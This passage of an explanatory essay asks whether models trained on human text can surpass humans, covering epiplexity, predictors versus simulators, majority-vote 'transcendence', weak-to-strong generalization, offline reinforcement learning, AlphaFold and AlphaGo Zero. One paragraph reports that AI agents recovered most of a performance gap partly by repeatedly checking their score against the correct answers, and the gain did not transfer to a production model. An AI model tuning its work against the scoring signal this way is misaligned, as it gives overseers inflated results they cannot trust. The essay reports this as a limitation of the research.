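2. The order of the data makes no difference, because H(X) + H(Y|X) = H(Y) + H(X|Y), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Yet language models predict English better from left to right than backwards.
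3. Learning to predict data only means matching its distribution, so a model cannot learn anything that the generating process did not use.

They note that someone could reasonably conclude from the last statement that pretraining on human data will never take AI past human intelligence. But all three statements hold only for an observer with unlimited computing time.

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so researchers estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The simplest estimate is the area under the training loss curve and above its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens, the area is a million bits. On random data the curve never falls, and on very simple data it falls at once and stays flat, so both give a small area. The area is large only when the model improves steadily over a long period of training.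 This method is a heuristic without guarantees. A more rigorous method trains a student network on a teacher network's output and adds up the differences between their predictions. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, but the two methods rank datasets similarly.

Their experiments with cellular automata show how much the generating program affects what a network can learn from the data. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each on or off, in which every cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so eight bits can specify one. The researchers ran three of the rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the first. With rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the networks soon predicted perfectly and had little to learn. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule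 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are equally short and took equally long to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a network could learn.

Another experiment directly tests whether a learner can find more structure than the generating program contains. The program creates a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probability of each symbol coming next. It uses the table to write a sequence of 512 symbols, then prints the table with the entries for some of the symbols missing, followed by the sequence. The program has the whole table, so it never has to infer a missing entry. A network that reads the output can look up the printed entries, but it has to infer the missing ones from the symbols that have appeared so far.

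A small three-layer network learned first to look up entries and later to infer them. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that combines the two skills. Estimated epiplexity was higher when the program hid some of the table than when it hid all or none, as expected if only the mixed cases require both skills. The network acquired a procedure for inferring a table from a sequence, even though the program that generated its training data contained no such procedure.

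A single counterexample refutes a general principle, so the third paradox's statement is false for real learners. But this falls well short of showing that human text can produce superhuman ability. The people who wrote the web already infer causes from evidence, so to surpass them a model would have to find useful structure that they had missed, which is harder than outdoing a random table.

More computing power extracts only a limited amount of structure from a fixed dataset. When Finzi and colleagues combine their rough estimate of epiplexity with published scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow, the dataset's epiplexity levels off as computing power increases. With the exponent they quote for language, doubling the dataset raises that limit by about 65%. The supply of text therefore has some theoretical importance, but the limit is on how much structure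 a model can absorb, and we can infer little from it about which abilities that structure supports.

Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures how much structure a model learns, not whether that structure is useful for a given task. In a chess experiment, they trained networks on online games in two formats, one giving the moves before the final position and the other giving the final position first. The second format gave higher epiplexity and is harder, because the network has to infer how the game could have reached that position. After further training on 50,000 examples, a network that had learned from the harder format was clearly better at judging which side was ahead than one that had learned from the easier format. The two did about equally well on chess puzzles.

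### Predictors and imitators

A mystery novelist has the same advantage over the reader that the program with the whole table has. Finzi and colleagues quote Ilya Sutskever's remark that a model able to predict the murderer's name must have worked out who did it from the evidence. The novelist, by contrast, may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues.

Yudkowsky's distinction between predictors and imitators rests on this difference. An imitator has to produce something the author might have written, whereas a predictor has to assign a high probability to what the author did write. In *GPTs are predictors not imitators* he contrasts language models with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. The first network could fool the second with a list of products and their prime factors by choosing its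 own primes and multiplying them. A language model halfway through somebody else's list has to predict the factors of a product it didn't choose.

With large primes, the difference can be measured in bits. Suppose an author picks two primes of 1,024 bits each, about 308 decimal digits, and prints their product followed by the primes, smaller one first. There are roughly 2^1,013 primes of that length, so the author's choice of two contains about 2,000 bits of information. A perfect predictor can't know the product in advance, so it needs those 2,000 bits to encode it. It then factors the product and predicts both primes with certainty.

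A predictor that cannot factor also needs about 2,000 bits for the product, but it then needs roughly another 1,000 for the first prime, after which it can find the second by division without further bits. If the primes had come before the product, the same predictor would have needed only 2,000 bits in total, because it could have multiplied them. The extra 1,000 bits come entirely from its inability to factor. Classical entropy does not include them, because it is the same in either order.

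Yudkowsky gives less artificial examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in an experiment, which the researchers may have been unable to foresee. A writer can spend an hour on a rap battle, but a model has to predict it token by token, with a fixed number of computing steps for each. Predicting exactly which error a person will make also takes more understanding than making it. He compares such a predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to reproduce their errors on stage, though she need not be prone to them herself.

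### Whether the incentive produces the ability

A learner may still reach a limit even if its task has none. Prediction is also not unusual in leaving room above human performance. One commenter on the essay observes that practically every task does, including chess and calculating digits of pi.

According to the theory of predictive coding, the human brain learns largely by predicting its next sensory input and correcting its errors. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares AI to the brain to argue that a system trained to predict need not be a mere predictor. But the comparison also supports sceptics who doubt that an incentive to exceed human ability is enough. Greater than human intelligence would help in predicting everything a person will see and hear, yet human brains trained on that task have human intelligence. A learner's abilities depend on its size, design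 and data as well as the difficulty of its task.

Finzi and colleagues also tested this experimentally. They ran rule 30 for four steps on rows of 32 cells, hid up to five of the starting cells from a network and trained it to predict the result. The network reached the best possible loss, but the computing it needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if it had to test every combination (32 for five cells). At that rate, finding a 1,024-bit prime factor would be infeasible, however much training rewarded it.

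The incentive to learn to solve the rarest problems is also tiny. Suppose that once in every trillion tokens, a list of large primes adds an avoidable 1,000 bits to a model's total loss. Learning to factor would then lower its average loss by a billionth of a bit per token. The improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on OpenAI's code was tens of millions of times as large. Partial progress also wouldn't lower the loss, because a number close to the right factor doesn't help predict the factor's digits after the first few.

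This objection is weaker for common problems that a model can learn to solve gradually. Millions of documents describe a patient's symptoms before the diagnosis or an experiment before its outcome, and a slightly better grasp of medicine or physics would make many of them slightly easier to predict. The network in the random tables experiment improved this way, learning a harder skill after an easier one.

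Even there, little improvement may be possible. Yudkowsky suggests that no human may be smart enough to predict some news stories in advance, but perhaps nothing else could either. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that AI forecasters are now almost as accurate as the best human ones and are improving quickly. If the best people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict about world events, the systems will level off at or slightly above human accuracy. Otherwise, they will go far beyond it. Leveling off would reflect a limit on how predictable events are, which people would face too, rather than a limit on learning from human text.

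### Asking a predictor for superhuman work

A model might acquire superhuman abilities in order to predict text and still not use them when someone asks it a question. Suppose a user asks a base model to continue the heading "A cure for Alzheimer's disease, written by a superintelligence". Every text in its training data with a heading like that came from a person, usually someone writing fiction, so the best prediction is science fiction with a plausible-sounding cure. Making the model a better predictor would not help, because it would only assign a higher probability to a human having written the text.

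*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, calls a model trained to predict text a "simulator" and the characters and processes in its output "simulacra". The two can differ greatly in ability. A capable model can continue a conversation between two fools, and its training rewards it for reproducing their foolishness accurately. In Janus's account, such a model is trained for realism rather than truth, so a wrong answer is the correct continuation wherever a person would probably have given one.

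Yudkowsky ends his essay by denying that these models are simulators, but the disagreement is partly verbal. According to the comment that quotes Janus, people use "GPT" for two things, and only the second is a simulator. The first is the network, which outputs probabilities for the next token, and the second is the process of repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running the network again. The network can therefore be a predictor in Yudkowsky's sense while the text the process generates is a simulation in Janus's. Yudkowsky's actress is likewise distinct from her roles, and an audience that had only seen her play fools would underestimate her.

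A user can sometimes get better work from a model by prompting it to imitate a more reliable source. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* describes Janus's finding that GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt looked like the output of a Python program than when it asked for a sorted list. The records people leave behind include the output of processes more reliable than people, such as Python's sorting, and a model can learn to continue that output instead. The essay adds that it was generally hard to get economic value out of pure simulators, and that Janus's prompts did little to change that.

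Janus's *Simulators* also replies directly to the ceiling claim. It argues that the most a model can learn from a set of examples is the rules that connect them all, rather than just the most capable example, much as a physicist can infer laws from a few observed orbits and then calculate orbits that nobody has seen. With those rules, a model could predict how situations that never occurred in its data would unfold. How well this works depends on whether the rules a real network learns still hold so far from its examples, which the analogy with physics does not establish.

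The objection is weakest where the world determined what the human author wrote. A chemist who reports a melting point copies it from an instrument, so a model that predicts the report well has to predict the melting point well, and it can do so without imitating anyone cleverer than a chemist. An unsolved problem in mathematics is a harder case. After the words "Here is a proof of Goldbach's conjecture", the most likely human continuation is a flawed proof. A user could try to make a correct proof the most likely continuation by adding the layout of a leading journal and the names of respected referees, but a sufficiently good predictor might still assign a higher probability to a hoax, since hoaxes are easier to write than proofs.

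A more direct remedy is to train the model further to produce correct answers, not merely likely ones. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay remarked that by 2024 this had already made the question of a pure predictor only theoretical. A reward for valid proofs would favor a correct proof of Goldbach's conjecture even if no human would have written it, but the model would then be learning from a proof checker as well as from human text.

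## Can a model outperform every person whose data it learned from?

A model can sometimes outperform everyone it learned from without a proof checker or other outside test. When many people answer the same question and make different mistakes, their most common answer is often more reliable than any one person's. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use the title word to mean that a model scores higher than the best of the experts who produced its training data. They proved that plain imitation cannot achieve this under simple assumptions, but that a small change in how the model picks its answers can.

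### Why plain imitation falls short of the best expert

Suppose *k* experts answer a large number of questions, and a model learns to predict their answers. Let R(f₁), …, R(f_k) be the experts' average scores on a set of test questions, such as the share that each gets right, and let R(f̂) be the model's score. Transcendence means that

R(f̂) > max(R(f₁), …, R(f_k))

The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and that every expert answers each question equally often. Since a perfect predictor matches its data, it gives each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If the model then draws its answers at random according to those probabilities, its score is an average too:

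R(f̂) = (R(f₁) + … + R(f_k)) / k

An average cannot exceed the largest value in it. If three doctors diagnose 90%, 70% and 50% of cases correctly, the model gets 70% right, because it in effect copies the answer of one of them at random for each case.

The copy does worse than the best teacher unless all the teachers are equally good, which is a bleaker result than Silver and Sutton's argument about copying. Real imitators can do worse still, because small errors can lead them into situations that no expert faced. But even without a reward or some other correcting signal, an imitator has a mechanism for improving on the expert in the last step, where the model turns its probabilities into an answer. This contradicts the usual conclusion, stated by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, that no such mechanism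 exists.

### Choosing the likeliest answer as a vote

A setting called the temperature controls that step. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 become about 0.84 and 0.16. At temperatures close to zero, the model almost always gives its most likely answer.

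If each expert answers a given question the same way every time, the model's probability for an answer is the share of experts who give it. The most likely answer is then the one that the most experts give, so sampling at low temperature works like a vote among the experts, even though the model was never given their identities or a record of their votes.

Say that five doctors each have to choose between two diagnoses, and that each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has a probability of

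10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.35 + 0.26 + 0.08 ≈ 0.68

The 10 is the number of ways to choose which three doctors are right, and the 5 is the number of ways to choose which four are. With 101 such doctors, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

The benefit of voting depends on the doctors making their mistakes independently. If they all learned from the same textbook and make the same mistakes, the majority is right 60% of the time, no more often than a single doctor. If each is right only 40% of the time, five independent doctors reach the right verdict in 32% of cases, because voting amplifies whichever tendency most voters share. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren correctly argued that bacteria caused most of them. A vote among the medical texts of the time would have gone against Marshall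 and Warren.

When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can pick the right one even if every voter is usually wrong. Suppose two experts each give the right answer 40% of the time, but one gives wrong answer A the other 60% of the time and the other gives wrong answer B. Averaged across the two experts, the right answer gets 40% and each wrong answer gets 30%, so a model that always picks the likeliest answer is always right. Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature also lets a model outperform every expert it learned from when a single expert knows the best answer but sometimes picks at random, and when several experts each know one area and guess elsewhere.

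### The chess experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on chess games from Lichess, a free chess website. The full collection contained about a billion games from January to October 2023. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The networks predicted the text of each game one character at a time and were given no board, rules or player ratings. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

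The researchers then measured each network's rating in 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player whose games they had learned from. Their advantage disappeared at higher temperatures, as expected from the proof. The network capped at 1500 did not outperform the strongest players in its data at any temperature.

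Most of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning for the network capped at 1000 by an average of about two percentage points per move, but by more than five points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder. If they blunder in different ways, the sensible move is still the most common choice.

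Zhang and colleagues think the third network failed because the players it learned from were too alike. In their view, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player does not resemble a 2000 player who does. To check this, they looked at positions that occurred more than a hundred times and found that the moves played did become less varied as the rating cap rose, although such positions come mainly from openings and endgames. A simpler explanation could be that a small network that is never shown the board can't play much above 1500, whoever it learns from.

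Every newcomer to Lichess starts with a rating of 1500, so the experiment shows a model surpassing the players whose games it learned from, not people in general. The paper states that removing errors is no evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Specialists who know different things

Voting works best when everyone answers the same questions, but people who write on the web mostly address different ones. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes skill denoising, the voting effect, from skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested all three with a network of invented facts about fictional people and places, so that a model could not have learned the answers in pretraining. They trained language models on short paragraphs about these people and places, written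 by simulated experts who each held some true beliefs and some false ones.

Denoising works only if the experts' errors are unrelated. When 100 experts each knew 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' own 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the same true answer, while the other 80 gave many different false ones. Real people's errors are seldom this unrelated. If 30 of the 80 had shared a popular myth, the model would have repeated the myth at low temperature.

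Selection works even when people share misconceptions, provided that they write more about what they know. For example, a doctor might answer 90% of medical questions correctly and 50% of legal ones, while a lawyer has the opposite strengths. On a test with equal numbers of both, each would score 70%. If each writes 80% of the text about their own field and the other writes the rest, a model that imitates the text at a temperature of 1 is right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% of the time in both fields, so it beats both of them overall without any voting. The earlier proof does not rule this out, because it applies only when both experts write equally often about every question.

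For two experts *a* and *b*, the condition is that the average over test questions of

(r_a − r_b) × (g_a − g_b)

must be positive, where r_a and r_b are the experts' expected scores on a question and g_a and g_b are the shares of the text about it that each one wrote. In other words, whoever knows more about a question should usually have written more about it. In the experiments, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model still reached almost perfect accuracy. But the imaginary model that scored 82% in medicine is still worse at it than the doctor. Selection by itself lets a model outperform every individual across all fields together, which is a much lower bar than outperforming the best individual in each.

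Generalization is the most interesting of the three for the ceiling claim, because it covers questions that no single expert could answer. If one expert knows only who wrote a book, and another knows only where that writer was born, neither can say where the book's author was born. Abreu and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on single facts and on 80,000 examples of two-step facts that a single expert knew in full. They then tested it on two-step questions that required combining different experts' knowledge. The model answered 34% correctly, against 20% for simple guessing strategies such as naming the most common answer of the right type. Rephrasing the single facts in varied ways raised the score to 37%.

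The model knew almost all of the single facts but mostly failed to connect them. When it wrote down the intermediate step, its accuracy rose to more than 60%. Writing the step down splits one question that nobody could answer into two that somebody could, so the task requires selection instead of generalization.

Such combinations can be real discoveries. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described blood changes in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers, and that an unconnected group of papers reported that fish oil has the opposite effects on blood. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later clinical trial gave the idea some support. This weakens Silver and Sutton's point that new discoveries lie outside every existing record, since some follow from existing records that nobody has read together. However,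 it took a trial to find out whether Swanson was right, and many equally plausible combinations turn out to be worthless.

### Students who know more than their teachers

A model can also surpass its teacher because it knew more than the teacher to begin with. Researchers at OpenAI studied this because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and the human ratings in reading B would then come from the weaker party. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small language model as a stand-in for the human. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. To measure success, they calculated how much of the gap between the two models the student closed:

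gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On standard language tasks, a GPT-4 model with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also reinforced the model's own confident answers. Results on chess puzzles were mixed. Students recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how developers use human ratings.

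The student succeeds because pretraining has already taught it most of what the task requires, so it needs the labels mainly to identify the task. Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones. But with unlimited labels, a student that fitted them perfectly would reproduce every mistake and do no better than its teacher, so the gain depends on the student not fully imitating the teacher. In several experiments, the student's accuracy peaked partway through training and then fell as it learned the teacher's errors.

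Later work has clarified these conditions. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* that students tend to gain more when they make more decisive predictions, much as a low temperature helps a model trained on many experts. In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) analysed simple networks in which the student's error can shrink with the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth can cut the student's to a hundredth. They also identified conditions under which the student gains nothing. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes a case in which the student improves only if the number of labelled examples is within a certain range, and adding labels beyond that range makes it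 worse.

Differences between teacher and student matter, as they do among voters. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 pairs of models and found larger gains where the two made different mistakes. It also found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so a vote among the best models is less useful than their number suggests. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that students often did worse than their teachers when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. This is discouraging for supervising models on problems beyond human reach, since those problems would differ in kind from the ones people can label.

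In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of them spent seven days tuning existing methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%. However, the agents could submit predictions and see their score as often as they liked, so the correct answers guided their search for a method even though the student never trained on those answers. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

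No student model in these experiments surpassed humanity. Burns and colleagues point out that their large models were pretrained on text by people who could do the tasks well, so the weak labels may only have brought out skills that people had already demonstrated. Weak supervision might bring out superhuman skills in the same way, but pretraining would first have to produce them.

### Joining the best parts of recorded attempts

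Human records often show both what people did and how it turned out. Offline reinforcement learning uses those outcomes. The system learns from a fixed collection of past attempts and their rewards, and never acts for itself during training.

Suppose two taxi drivers record their trips from a hotel to an airport, and both routes cross the same bridge. The first driver takes 20 minutes to reach the bridge and 40 more to reach the airport. The second takes 40 minutes to the bridge and 20 from there. An imitator that follows one of them at random on each stretch averages 60 minutes, the same as the drivers. An offline learner works backwards from the outcomes. It learns that the trip from the bridge to the airport can take 20 minutes, then looks for the fastest way to the bridge, and so arrives in 40 minutes, faster than either driver. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this trajectory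 stitching and notes that systems trained to imitate whole recorded sequences are worse at it, even when users ask them for a high reward.

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) shows that no offline method can do much better than imitation if the data comes from a perfect expert and nothing else is known about the task. On long tasks, though, offline reinforcement learning from sufficiently varied and flawed attempts can beat imitation of an expert. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang, 2025) gives an extreme example from factory scheduling, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as soon as possible. The system produced better schedules when it learned from random schedules than when it learned from the output of stronger scheduling methods, because random schedules cover more of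 the possible choices. Scheduling suits offline reinforcement learning unusually well because the system can get an exact score for each decision from the data.

Results from human games have been more modest. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) trained agents on 1.4 million games of StarCraft II, a fast strategy game, by players in the top 22%. They rated the agents on a scale where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The agent that only imitated the players reached 1,380, and the researchers describe it as "a smoothed version" of everyone in the data. Their best three agents, which also used the results of the games, reached between 1,548 and 1,578. The final version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program, reached 2,968 on the same scale, but it had also learned from games that it played itself, with vastly more computing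 power.

*Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (Grigsby, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared AI agents directly with people. After offline reinforcement learning on 475,000 human battles, the largest model had a 41–58% chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent, depending on the version of the game. That is about average for the dedicated players of these old versions. When the researchers added battles between their own models to the training data, the chance rose to 64–80%, which put the best agents among the top 10% of active players.

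Stitching should in principle allow a learner to surpass every player in its data, and in the scheduling problem it surpassed the methods that had generated the data. But in complicated games, the data contain only a tiny fraction of the possible situations. Mathieu and colleagues estimate that a StarCraft player has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step. If a learner overestimates the value of an action that nobody tried, the data cannot correct the error.

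### When the world supplies the answers

In all these cases, people or models used in their place chose the actions or gave the answers. AlphaFold instead learned mainly from laboratory measurements, and it quickly surpassed human experts at predicting the shapes of new proteins. Rothman (2023) stresses in *Starting at Go* how much AlphaFold depended on decades of experiments by structural biologists.

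AlphaFold had a fair test in CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Researchers receive the sequences of proteins and try to predict their shapes while other groups determine the same shapes by experiment, and independent assessors then compare the two, as *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains. In 2020, the version later described in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) had a total score of 244.0, while the second-placed team had 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. It also far outperformed teams in which human experts guided the predictions, and its error sometimes approached that expected of the experiments, according to *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21*.

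AlphaFold is consistent with the proof that an imitator cannot beat its best teacher, because it learned from the structures of real proteins rather than from biologists' predictions. Even a mediocre imitation of that data could surpass every biologist. Similarly, a chess model that learns from the moves of a superhuman engine could surpass every human player without surpassing the engine. GraphCast, a weather forecasting model that Google DeepMind published in 2023, learned from about four decades of reconstructed global weather and outperformed the leading conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the quantities tested. Meteorologists had used a physical model to fill the gaps between measurements in its training data, but GraphCast's accuracy was not limited by any person's forecasting skill.

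Both systems became superhuman through supervised learning, without needing trial and error. They predicted known answers and corrected their errors, as a base model does with text. This is the clearest evidence that prediction as a method is not limited to human performance, and that what matters is where the answers come from. A language model's training text contains both kinds of answer, so the model can learn some things about the world more accurately than any of the writers knew them, such as how often patients with a certain set of test results recover.

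### Which advantages over people these mechanisms explain

Pooling many people's knowledge and taking a majority vote among their answers most easily explain gains in breadth and reliability. A model that has learned from specialists in every field can outperform any one person across all those fields together, since no one could read as much. Voting also lets it beat the best doctor on cases where she makes a mistake from haste or fatigue and most of her colleagues get the answer right. But voting can't help it beat her on a case that only she understands. A low sampling temperature, which reduces occasional mistakes by favoring the most common answer, would make the model side with her colleagues and lose her rare insight.

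To correct an error that almost everyone shares, a model has to give evidence more weight than opinion. Pathologists had reported spiral bacteria in human stomachs for decades before Marshall and Warren. A model might have connected those reports with what doctors knew about ulcers and suspected an infection, as Swanson came to suspect fish oil. Its training would not have rewarded it for saying so, because the next medical text it had to predict would probably have attributed ulcers to stress.

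New concepts are harder to explain. In the late sixteenth century, Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets more accurately than anyone before him. A model trained to predict his measurements might have forecast the planets better than any astronomer of the day, because its training data recorded where the planets actually were. Johannes Kepler found that they move in ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples. Abreu and colleagues call the ability to form such concepts skill discovery and say their framework does not include it. The experiments with voting, specialists and weak teachers do not test for it either, since the researchers already knew the right answers in each one.

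## What did systems for games and formal proof gain by making their own data?

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are far too many possible continuations for anyone to work through, so in most positions nobody knows the best move. A program much stronger than every professional must therefore have found good moves that human records do not identify as good. DeepMind built such programs both with and without human games, so Go allows an unusually clean comparison of the two ways of learning.

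### How AlphaGo Zero improves without a teacher

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the loop that trained it:

1. The network proposes moves by giving each one a probability.
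2. A tree search improves on the proposals. It runs 1,600 simulations, each following one line of play from the current position. A simulation favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates who is winning there, and the program updates the average value of every move along the line.
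3. The program chooses a move according to how often the search tried it. It plays both sides this way until the game ends and the rules decide the winner.
4. An algorithm adjusts the network so that its proposals come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the final result.
5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

For each position, the adjustment reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

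plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. Here z is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not, and v is the network's estimate of that result. The sum runs over all moves a, where p(a) is the probability the network gave the move and π(a) is the probability the search gave it. The sum has the same form as the loss in a language model's pretraining, but the target is the search's choice instead of a person's.

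Suppose the network gives a probability of 60% to capturing a stone and 5% to a quiet defensive move. The search looks ahead and finds that the capture lets the opponent surround a large group, so it uses 70% of its simulations on the defensive move. Training then raises the network's probability for that move towards 70%. In similar positions, the next search starts with the better move and can use its simulations to examine what follows.

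AlphaGo Zero's network is therefore also trained by imitation, but the player it imitates is the network combined with search, which is stronger than the network alone and improves whenever the network does. After 40 days of training, the network alone had a rating of 3,055 and the network with search had 5,185, which means the network alone would almost never win.

If the search relied on wrong estimates, it would mislead the network. The games' final results correct such errors, because a network that rates lost positions as won is repeatedly trained on games where such positions led to losses. A training pass might still not improve the network, so a new network replaced the old one in generating games only if it won more than 55% of 400 test games against it. Silver and colleagues also added random noise to the proposals during training so that the search might try moves that looked unpromising.

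### Go with and without human games

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first trained on thousands of human games, according to DeepMind (2017). They learned to predict experts' moves and then improved through self-play.

| Program | Human games | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | At the start | Several months | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | None | 3 days, 4.9 million games | Beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
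| AlphaGo Master | At the start | Not stated | Beat top professionals 60–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | None | 40 days, 29 million games | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win exaggerates the harm done by human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design. When Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games, two of the changes each raised the rating by about 600 points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it had AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm. But it also used hand-written descriptions of positions, so the human games may not fully explain its loss to AlphaGo Zero.

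Master's record against people matters more for the claim that human data sets a ceiling. Master began by imitating humans and still won all 60 of its games against top professionals, so starting from human data does not hold a system at human level once it practises against itself. This is compatible with Silver and Sutton's guarded claim about imitation "in isolation", but not with a broader claim that human data limits any system that learns from it.

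To test imitation on its own, Silver and colleagues trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of strong players on KGS, an online Go server. It chose the same move as the human 60.4% of the time, a record for that collection of games. At first it played far better than AlphaGo Zero, whose play was still close to random. Within 24 hours AlphaGo Zero could beat it, although the human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves and the results of their games. The theory of log-perplexity allows for this, since a network can be better at predicting human moves and still be the weaker player. The two networks did not train on equal amounts of data, but the ability to produce millions of new games is one of the advantages of self-play.

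AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people knew about Go. After three hours it focused on capturing stones, as beginners do, and after 19 hours its games showed the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive. It found corner sequences that professionals use, but later played previously unknown variations more often. It learned ladders surprisingly late. These zigzag captures, which can run across the whole board, are among the first things human players learn.

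People still supplied AlphaGo Zero with the rules, the scoring method, the learning algorithm and a network shaped to fit the board. It had the human-built environment of reading C of "human data alone", without the human records of readings A and B. Silver and Sutton argue that new knowledge lies outside existing records, and AlphaGo Zero's new corner sequences are discoveries in that sense.

### Chess and shogi

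AlphaZero applied nearly the same algorithm to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, using 5,000 specialised chips to generate games. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, the champion chess program of 2016, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program, Elmo, and 61% of its Go games against a version of AlphaGo Zero. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

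*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported an earlier match of 100 games in which AlphaZero did not lose to Stockfish. Each program had a fixed minute per move. The later match allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, so its result is a better guide to the programs' relative strength.

Stockfish was already far stronger than any person, using an evaluation of positions that strong players and programmers had designed by hand. Human knowledge and search had also been enough for IBM's Deep Blue to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. So chess programs could surpass people while still relying on human knowledge. Through self-play, AlphaZero learned to judge positions better than the rules experts had written, and it used that judgement in its search.

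Chess programs that began with human knowledge have since kept up with those that learned from self-play. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish now judges positions with a neural network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) traces the training of one version's network to an older Stockfish that relied on human rules of thumb. Stockfish's developers have also used Leela's self-play data, so the two approaches have partly merged.

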